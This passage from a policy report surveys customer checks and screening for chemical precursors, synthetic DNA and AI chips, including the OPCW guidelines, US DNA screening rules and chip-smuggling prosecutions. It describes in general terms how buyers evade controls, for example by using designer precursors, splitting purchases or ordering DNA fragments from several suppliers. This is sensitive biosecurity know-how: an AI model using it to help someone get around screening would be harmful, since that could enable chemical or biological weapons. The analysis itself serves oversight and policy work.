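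Retail limits had a similar history. Federal and state laws restricted sales of cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor, and the number of methamphetamine laboratories and dump sites found by police fell from roughly 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 it had risen above 15,000. The Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013) attributes the rise to new small-scale production methods and to groups of buyers who each bought up to the legal limit. The limits worked against single large purchases but did much less against purchases split among many people and shops, which sellers could detect only by sharing their records.

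Sellers abroad may not check their customers at all. For a 2024 investigation, Reuters reporters ordered fentanyl ingredients online, mostly from sellers in China. A few sellers were swindlers, but the reporters received 12 chemicals that could be used to make the drug. This shows that a buyer with no laboratory or licence could get a range of precursors by post. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it can't be used to estimate how often checks fail across the market.

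Mondaq's *CBP Seeks Comment On ANPRM Regarding New Requirements To Provide Greater Visibility* (2026) reports that US Customs and Border Protection invited comments in September 2026 on possible new information requirements for imports. Importers might have to state a product's composition or grade and provide the documents that the foreign exporter filed in its own country. The proposal covers imports in general, and the agency has not yet drafted a rule.

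### The OPCW's guidelines for chemical sellers

The OPCW has published customer-check guidance meant for the whole chemical trade. The OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) describes the intended users as manufacturers, distributors and regulators, especially in countries with limited resources. Experts produced a first draft in Colombo, Sri Lanka, in 2024, and 15 people from 13 countries revised it in Nairobi in February 2025. Member states could then nominate reviewers, with at most one place per country. According to the OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Review of the Indicative Guidelines* (2025), the reviewers had two weeks to comment before an online workshop on 15 December 2025.

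The finished *Indicative Guidelines on Know Your Customer (KYC) in the Chemical Supply Chain* came out a year later, during the annual conference of member states. The guidelines give sellers practical tools to identify risks and detect suspicious transactions before supplying a chemical, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). They cover explosives and illegal drugs as well as chemical weapons, and were written partly in response to the growth of online sales.

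The word "indicative" in the title means that the guidelines are non-binding advice, and a government that wanted to enforce them would have to put them into its own law. They are also too new for anyone to know whether sellers will use them.

A small distributor might find a ready-made form more useful than a set of principles. The *TESI User Guide* (2024) from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, explains one such tool. For each order, the seller completes sections on verifying the customer and the transport, and the tool stores the completed orders in a database. A firm that had only invoices could then search these records when it received a trace request. The transport section is sensible because failed traces often end at freight companies.

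Trade associations can also put pressure on their members. The International Chemical Trade Association represents more than 1,300 distributors and runs a programme on responsible distribution (OPCW, 2022). An association can make good practice a condition of membership, but the careless traders who most worry investigators have little reason to join. Experts at a workshop compared compulsory and voluntary schemes and found a very broad range of both, involving regulators, industry bodies, police and border agencies (OPCW, 2017).

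### The lapse of US chemical site security

Someone who cannot pass a customer check may try to steal the chemicals instead, or get a job at the warehouse to gain access to them. ICC Compliance Center's *Chemical Precursors and Due Diligence*, which advises Canadian companies, warns that insiders may exploit their access and recommends locked storage and regular stock counts as well as customer checks.

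From 2007 the United States required such measures at high-risk sites under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). A site that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. The department decided which sites were high-risk, and each high-risk site had to write a security plan, have it approved and accept inspections. Sites whose chemicals someone might steal or divert also had to consider who was buying those chemicals, and the government's guidance recommended a know-your-customer programme.

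The programme's time-limited authorisation from Congress expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill in the Senate without a full debate. The programme then covered about 3,200 sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, had been checking some 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist database. The agency said more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap.

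Two years later Congress had still not renewed the programme. The agency can no longer enforce security plans, check the names of staff and visitors, or require sites to report their chemicals. It offers free advice through a voluntary scheme called ChemLock. Many companies have presumably kept the fences and cameras they had already paid for. The greater loss may be information, because a site that has acquired dangerous chemicals since July 2023 has had no duty under CFATS to report them.

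The United States also has no close equivalent to the EU's rules on selling explosives precursors. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers have used. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but had not completed it when CFATS lapsed. The country has also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons abroad, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

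### Chemicals that are not on any list

The main objection to all these lists is that a capable chemist can start from a chemical that isn't listed. Fentanyl is the clearest case. The UN's drug commission put two of its precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, as traffickers moved to chemicals still legal to trade. Some producers also use "designer precursors", close relatives of a controlled chemical made specifically to avoid the controls. The European Commission's 2020 evaluation of the EU rules treated designer precursors as a major weakness.

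Lawmakers can respond by listing families of chemicals rather than single substances, as several entries in the convention's schedules do, so that a small change to a molecule does not take it off the list. Someone could still start with a much simpler chemical, and no government could restrict all of those without disrupting ordinary industry.

Catch-all controls cover goods that are not on a control list. In the US, for example, unlisted goods need a licence if the seller knows they are going to a weapons programme. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a government can also require a licence by telling an exporter that a particular shipment may be intended for such a programme. An exporter that finds this out for itself must tell the government.

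A listed chemical needs a licence even if the seller suspects nothing, but a catch-all control depends on what somebody knows, so a smuggler with a convincing story can get past it. Knowledge is also hard to prove afterwards, as the Iranian claimants found when a Dutch court dismissed their case against Melchemie. The control works best when a government has intelligence about the buyer and passes it to the seller in time. A government can also remove the question of knowledge by banning exports of a common chemical to a single suspect country, as the EU did with isopropanol for Syria.

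Watch lists involve sellers before a chemical is controlled. The EU and the UN's International Narcotics Control Board both keep lists of uncontrolled chemicals that illicit drug makers are known to use, and ask companies to report unusual orders. Canada's federal police have published a similar list for industry, which ICC Compliance Center describes as extensive but not exhaustive. Authorities can add a chemical to a watch list quickly because listing it doesn't restrict trade. However, companies can ignore the lists, and traffickers can read the published ones too. For its second group of explosives precursors, the EU lets customers buy freely but legally requires sellers to report suspicious orders, so companies can't simply ignore the list.

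Substitution is also usually harder than the objection implies. Someone who starts with a simpler chemical has to do more of the production themselves, which takes more skill, time and equipment. The methamphetamine figures suggest that a well-organised trade can adapt within months, but that trade had many producers and a large income. A small group making its first attempt would probably take longer, and might give up or draw attention to itself.

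Sellers also have a chance to spot illicit drug makers when they buy equipment. In a 2026 report, the International Narcotics Control Board identified 11 industries, from confectionery to university laboratories, from which drug makers might acquire tablet presses, mixers and glassware. Vindobona's *UN Drug Control Board Sounds the Alarm* says that manufacturers usually document the first sale well, but that records often stop when a machine is resold through a dealer or an online auction. Customs officers have had trouble tracking this trade because the machines shared general tariff codes with other goods. More specific codes take effect on 1 January 2028. They will not help officers track 3D-printed parts, which for now wear out sooner than steel ones.

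## Customer checks for synthetic DNA, cultures and laboratory reagents

A DNA supplier can see the sequence a customer orders, so it can question most closely the few customers whose sequences match those of known pathogens. Sellers of most other laboratory goods learn much less from an order, and a dealer in second-hand tablet presses has to guess what a buyer will make with them.

### From web order to delivery

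Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech, an early gene supplier, tried out screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In November 2009, Blue Heron and four other firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose common protocol many suppliers still follow.

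Under that protocol, the customer gives an institution, shipping address, country, phone number and email address, and the supplier checks the customer's name against government lists of restricted parties. At this stage, the supplier knows about as much about the customer as a chemical distributor knows about a new account.

Software then compares the sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with a general databank such as GenBank, the US collection of publicly available DNA sequences. The general databank is needed because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. US guidance from 2010 recommends a "best match" rule, under which the supplier follows up if the sequence matches a regulated organism or toxin more closely than it matches any unregulated organism.

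The software also translates the DNA into protein, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so there are three possible starting positions on each of the two strands. The guidance recommends comparing all six translations with known proteins.

If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews it and accepts the order, rejects it, or accepts it subject to further checks on the customer. For these checks, the supplier asks what the sequence is for and independently verifies that the customer and institution are genuine. The account holder may be a purchasing office, so under the 2010 guidance suppliers should also question the "principal user" in the laboratory. A customer with no institution or publications can offer references. Since 2017, IGSC members have promised to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to government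 laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and companies that demonstrably do legitimate research.

If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier makes the DNA. If concerns remain, the guidance advises the supplier to contact the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find this difficult because customers trust them with confidential designs.

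IGSC members keep their screening records for eight years, which is also how long US prosecutors have to bring charges for possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose. If investigators attribute an engineered organism to a particular design, these records give them some chance of finding out who bought the DNA.

### Why the sequence determines how closely to check the customer

Very few buyers are malicious, so if suppliers fully investigated every customer, almost all the alarms would be false. A student who orders the gene for a fluorescent protein can do little harm with it, even under a false name. Whether the name and purpose are true matters much more when the order is for part of a toxin gene. A customer can lie about the purpose, but the supplier makes exactly the sequence ordered, so the sequence is better evidence than the stated purpose.

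US rules issued in 2024 required suppliers to verify a customer's legitimacy when a sequence was flagged. Suppliers could exempt sequences that qualified as sequences of concern but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025).

Screening results depend on how a "sequence of concern" is defined. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose sequences specific to organisms and toxins that the government already controlled, either on the Commerce Control List or as "select agents", pathogens and toxins that US officials consider a severe threat to health. Suppliers did not have to judge what was dangerous, and nobody had to restrict the DNA of a microbe that anyone could legally buy. But a harmful gene from an unlisted organism could pass screening. Commenters asked for a broader definition, and HHS replied that no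 objective criteria for one existed. A National Academies study that year also found that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease.

A legal definition can also be too broad. A 2004 US law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Its definition of the virus included any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices.

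HHS's revised 2023 guidance defines sequences of concern to include all those that contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity, whether or not the organism is regulated, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, ASPR. HHS asked suppliers to adopt this definition as soon as practical. The guidance also extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA, and cut the minimum sequence length that suppliers should be able to detect from 200 letters to 50.

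Screening shorter sequences makes false alarms more likely because a short piece contains less information for telling a dangerous gene from a harmless relative's version of it. Specialists therefore have more ambiguous matches to review. Coincidence is not the cause. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters (4⁵⁰), so an exact match by pure chance is very unlikely even in a databank of trillions of letters.

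### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010) had no legal force. It left out short single strands, called oligonucleotides, because making a pathogen from them was harder and screening would have been much more difficult for their producers. HHS also rejected a proposal for a shared list of approved customers because suppliers would have had to reveal their customers to one another and the list would have needed constant updating.

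In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US genomics institute, found that most suppliers were following the guidance voluntarily. It added that suppliers would have a strong incentive to comply if federally funded researchers could buy only from those that screened.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) adopted that approach in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes how the requirements were to be phased in. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 letters or more against the government's existing lists. From 13 October 2026, they would screen sequences of 50 letters or more, cover harmful sequences from unlisted sources, and look for short sequences that a buyer could combine.

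Nine days after the April 2025 date, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, strengthen its enforcement and seek to cover privately funded research. The deadline passed that August, and in September 2026 HHS was still promising the revision on its website.

It was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues describe the funding requirements as countermanded. But Ram's *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026), written on 2 October, said that suppliers would have to start detecting sequences by function on 13 October, although the promised guidance had not appeared. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had warned that reversals between administrations could weaken the incentive to adopt screening, and urged Congress to put the funding rule into law.

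The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main provisions. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 letters or more through a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
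- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. NIST will now maintain the list of sequences of concern and test how well suppliers and screening services perform. The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. US export guidance has no equivalent requirement.

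Violators can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, and the rollout ends in October 2027.

The main weakness of the US rules on synthetic DNA is that they do not cover privately funded laboratories, which carry out an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. A later administration could also revise the rules. NIST's duties under them depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

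### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, would close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to require gene suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and would set up a site at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

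The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by 12 November 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. NTI wants the sponsors to agree on a single text early in the next Congress. That text would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

Many suppliers want a law requiring screening. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a firm that skips screening may win an order over one that screens. Established suppliers would gain commercially from a rule that imposed the same costs on their cheaper rivals, but that does not make the argument wrong. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening and record-keeping in an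 open letter, published by GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

The table covers the US and three other jurisdictions. The non-US entries come from *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who must screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Taking effect in stages to October 2027 |
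| United States | S. 3741 | Gene suppliers, whoever the buyer is | Bill before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All firms that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including those with private customers | Stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |

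The European Commission's proposal goes further than US policy because it would apply regardless of who funds the research. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could impose penalties of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening.

The UK guidance also covers customers, sequences and benchtop machines, but it has no penalties and no funding condition like the American one. Mehta and Hopkins list no binding UK measure. China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

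### Cultures, machines and reagents

A seller of living cultures knows which organism it is supplying but has no design to check. The law is strictest for the organisms themselves. In the United States, anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent needs government authorisation, so a culture collection, which stores and distributes reference strains, cannot lawfully send anthrax bacteria to an unauthorised laboratory. The same rule covers the complete genomes of some select-agent viruses.

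The controls on transfers followed a 1995 case in which Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Congress ordered regulation of such transfers the following year. Authorisation does not prevent misuse by an authorised person, however, and the Justice Department concluded that such a person sent the anthrax letters.

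Unlisted microbes generally need no such authorisation. Large collections usually ask about the customer's institution and facilities, but this is mostly their own policy. Scientists also share cultures and plasmids with colleagues, so a strain can reach a laboratory that the collection has never checked. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) lists plasmids and live pathogens among the first targets of a new programme at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The programme will also look at contract research firms and automated laboratories, which do biological work for clients.

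A benchtop synthesizer needs a different kind of check because the customer buys it once and may use it for years. When the manufacturer approves the sale, it can't know which sequences the laboratory will want later or who will work there. The new US policy therefore requires the machine to run a job only if a verified sequence-screening service has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

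The requirement applies to new machines but not to those already in laboratories. For these, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University regards the existing machines as a continuing risk, according to 王.

DNA Script, which makes a benchtop machine for synthesizing short DNA strands, has appointed distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The company can still build the sequence check into the machine, but it probably depends on the distributors for much of the customer check. Monrad and colleagues say they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

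For other equipment, most controls apply to exports. The Australia Group's lists include certain fermenters and freeze-dryers, so an exporter in a member country may need a licence for them. Selling them to a laboratory in the same country usually involves no government check. Enzymes, growth media and buffers get the least scrutiny. A seller may check the customer's credit and delivery address, and export rules still apply if the buyer is on a restricted-party list or is a known weapons programme.

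In a 2004 paper, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening all DNA orders and licensing instruments and reagents. Governments have since taken up order screening but have not required licences for ordinary reagents. Almost every biology laboratory buys these reagents, so an order reveals very little about the buyer's intentions.

| Product sold within the United States | Main check |
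|---|---|
| Select-agent cultures and some complete viral genomes | Government authorisation |
| Other synthetic DNA and RNA | Compulsory for sales to federally funded researchers as the new policy takes effect, otherwise voluntary |
| New benchtop synthesizers | As for synthetic DNA, plus authorisation of each job |
| Used benchtop synthesizers already in laboratories | No check under the new policy |
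| Cultures of unlisted microbes | Mostly the collection's own policy |
| Fermenters, centrifuges, enzymes and growth media | Usually only ordinary commercial checks |

### Coverage, cost and false alarms

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. These 69 are less than 10% of suppliers, but they could handle a much larger share of orders because the biggest suppliers commonly screen. Some of the others may also screen without advertising it.

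A supplier's screening system may work poorly. Zakaria and colleagues report a test in which nearly all the suppliers approached, including most IGSC members, shipped DNA that better screening should have stopped. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 therefore cover performance. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

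Much of the cost of screening comes from the specialists who review matches. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that genes were getting cheaper while screening costs stayed roughly fixed. As an invented example, suppose a specialist costs $80 an hour and spends an hour on each match. The review takes 8% of the revenue from a $1,000 order and 80% from a $100 order. If only one order in a hundred needs a review, the average cost is 80 cents an order, which a supplier could easily spread across its customers. The false-alarm rate therefore matters a lot to a company that sells cheap DNA.

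Suppliers have tried to save money by screening orders without a specialist. In 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest synthetic DNA manufacturers, proposed automatically comparing orders with a preselected, continually updated list of dangerous sequences. Critics said this would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the companies had withdrawn the proposal by September.

SecureDNA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, went back to fully automated screening, using a different method designed to produce few false positives. It encrypts both the order and the database before comparing them, so the customer's design stays private and nobody can extract a catalogue of dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Switzerland, offers free open-source screening software. Small suppliers can use these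 tools instead of building their own, but they still need someone to deal with suspicious customers.

Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies for the UK and EU, and say the case for screening can be favourable even after allowing for suppliers' and researchers' concerns. Two of the organisations behind the paper, IBBIS and SecureDNA, provide screening tools, so they have an interest in wider adoption. More importantly, nobody can directly measure how likely somebody is to cause an epidemic with synthetic DNA or how often screening would prevent it, and any cost-benefit estimate depends on both.

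The case for screening depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose screening costs a country £10 million a year and an epidemic would cost it £100 billion. Screening then breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of an epidemic by one in 10,000. If the chance without screening is one in 1,000, screening has to prevent a tenth of such epidemics to break even. If the chance is one in 100,000, even perfect screening costs more than it saves. People who agree about what screening costs and how well it works can therefore still disagree about whether it is worth the money, because they estimate the chance of an epidemic differently.

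### Small laboratories, foreign suppliers and other routes

Researchers at well-known institutions are the easiest customers to check. A university scientist has an official email address, publications and a biosafety officer the supplier can call. A new company or an independent researcher may have none of these. In 2010, HHS allowed references as a substitute but rejected a proposed right to appeal refusals, because companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons. An honest customer who is refused can try another supplier, but this may look suspicious because a malicious customer would do the same.

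Supporters of screening reply that most customers never order a sequence of concern and so face only the basic identity check. That answer works for somebody making fluorescent proteins, but less so for a small vaccine company whose work requires pathogen genes. More orders will also need review as the definition of a sequence of concern broadens and the screening length falls. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the new US policy, expects it to create a great deal of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

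Small suppliers face a similar problem because they are less able than large firms to afford compliance staff. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the firms already in the market, and recommend expanding independent screening services that smaller companies can hire. Zakaria and colleagues suggest that suppliers with few resources begin by verifying a customer's institutional email address, affiliation and delivery address, and add stricter checks later. A determined buyer could probably get past those basic checks, but many suppliers now appear to do no screening.

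Differences between countries' rules are a harder problem. Researchers whom IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries said their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers will adopt US standards to keep their American customers, who account for 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

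That estimate seems optimistic for a policy that covers only federally funded buyers. A foreign supplier could screen only its American orders, unless US rules required it to screen all orders. Suppliers with no American customers would have no reason to change. The EU proposal would help because suppliers that didn't screen would risk losing a second large market.

Esvelt points out that a buyer could also order short pieces of a dangerous sequence from several suppliers, and Gronvall notes that biologists have many ways of modifying DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Other biologists argue that making a working pathogen takes practical skill that suppliers can't provide. If they are right, screening matters less for stopping novices, who would probably fail anyway, than for stopping trained people working alone, whom Esvelt hopes it will obstruct.

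AI design tools could weaken the sequence check. Most systems compare orders with known pathogens and toxins, but AI can design proteins that keep a known function with a less familiar sequence. Major suppliers have updated their software in response, but Zakaria and colleagues report that performance still varies between tools. Monrad and colleagues are funding new screening methods for this reason. They say they would give screening a lower priority if technical advances made it much less reliable than they had hoped.

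## Following AI chips from the factory to the buyer

A DNA supplier can read every sequence a customer orders. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, also receives its customer's design but often learns less from it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), contracts can bar the foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out how powerful the finished chip will be. The firms that handle the chip afterwards each have different information about it.

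| Firm | What it can check | What it cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | The designer's identity and parent company, the manufacturing process, the size of each die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) | The designer's own customers |
| Packaging firm | How many dies go into the finished chip | Who will buy the chip |
| Chip designer | Its direct customers and how much each one buys | Where a server maker's customers install the machines |
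| Server maker | The buyer's papers, premises and total orders | Where the servers go after delivery |
| Distributor or reseller | The next buyer's identity and source of payment | Later resales |
| Data centre | The customers who rent its machines | Anyone to whom those customers pass on access |

A buyer can deceive these firms in two main ways. A designer can lie to the foundry about what a chip is, or a customer can lie to a server maker about where genuine chips are going.

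### The TSMC die in a Huawei processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List.

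This trace reached a named customer in one step, which Conflict Armament Research rarely manages with mass-produced electronic parts. A die made to order normally has only one customer, and its layout identifies that customer even if someone has removed every printed mark. But the layout could not show how the dies Sophgo ordered ended up in Huawei's processor.

TSMC learned of the problem only after an outsider bought and dismantled the product. BIS had already given foundries a red flag for this situation, covering chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips use. BIS later concluded that some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. Foundries had no guidance on how to check a customer's claims about those chips.

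### The January 2025 rule for foundries

BIS changed the starting assumption. Under the foundry rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025, it presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one is a restricted AI chip for data centres. Before a foundry or packaging firm exports such a chip, it must get a licence or overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

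- The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorised" status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging firm packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

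The foundry calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres has about 22.5 billion, which is under the limit. If a packaging firm puts two of these dies in one chip, the total is 45 billion, which is over the limit, and the presumption stands. The foundry therefore has to know how the dies will be packaged to attest to the count reliably, which is why BIS accepts the count only from a foundry that does the packaging or from a packaging firm that BIS has vetted.

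The rule began with 33 approved designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Google's parent, Alphabet, and 24 approved packaging firms. Officials from several agencies reviewed each company's compliance record, ownership and trade in chips. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country under an arms embargo is ineligible, because BIS thinks such a company could face heavy pressure to mislead foundries.

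Authorised status is for designers that BIS has not yet vetted. Until 13 April 2026, a designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, had no parent in an embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Since that date, it must also have applied for approval, and the status lapses 180 days after the application. The foundry must report each quarter on every authorised designer it supplies, giving the designer's address and the products and quantities sold.

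Each report includes a KYC form. On it, the foundry answers whether there is reason to doubt that the designer is a genuine business, whether the designer or another party to the deal is on a US screening list, and whether the order has warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying. Any unresolved "yes" is a red flag.

A Chinese designer in Sophgo's position could no longer get a large AI die from TSMC by describing it as something else. The designer could not be approved or authorised, so TSMC would need either a licence or confirmation of a low transistor count from a firm that had seen the finished package. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose measures that manufacturers can verify themselves. It put the duty on foundries because few of them can make such chips, and it expected about 375 more licence applications a year.

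The remaining risk is a front company in an allied country. Until April 2026, such a company could qualify without government vetting if the foundry accepted its answers and reported them. The rule also does not address chips that approved designers sell to server makers, and the main US prosecutions all concern those chips.

### Three smuggling cases

Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, were the first to be convicted in the case US prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper. They pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export charges involving $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of processor that does most AI work. They came from a supplier in North Carolina, and shipping documents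 described them as less sensitive goods. Investigators seized some of the chips and said they had stopped about $100 million worth from leaving the US. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and prosecutors announced two related arrests.

Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets. Hsu paid for the chips with more than $50 million in transfers from companies and people with links to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong. The failure was in the ordinary check on the customer's business and finances. A supplier that asked how such a small firm would pay for the chips, and where it would run them, should have struggled to get a good answer.

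On 1 October 2026, police arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in southern California, on a three-count indictment over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He is charged with smuggling, conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to launder money. The charges are unproven and together carry a possible sentence of more than 20 years.

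Prosecutors say that Lui and others gave US manufacturers false documents about the servers' destination and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that US companies could sell the chips to buyers in those two countries without a licence. No official would therefore have reviewed the sales in advance, and the manufacturers' end-user checks were the main safeguard.

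EarthMade's bank may have had better evidence than the manufacturers. The company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms between January and October 2024, according to the indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping firms normally charge for moving goods and have little reason to pay for them. The manufacturers would not have seen those payments, because their own payments came from EarthMade.

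The largest case involves Super Micro, a Californian server maker. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges against its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan-based sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and outside contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses them of secretly diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

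According to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*, the indictment alleges that the men directed a Southeast Asian company to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that they diverted at least $510 million worth of those to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the orders, though news reports often give it as the value of the diverted servers.

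The three defendants are in different positions:

- Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to obstruct justice in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027.
- Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. That article gives a trial date of 2 November 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports a postponement to March 2027.
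- Chang was a fugitive when the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the charges, and Tom's Hardware still described him as one in October.

Super Micro is not a defendant and calls itself a victim of the scheme. It has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. The Hindustan Times article reports that the Justice Department is nevertheless investigating the company, which says it is cooperating. Singapore is also investigating. Its home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

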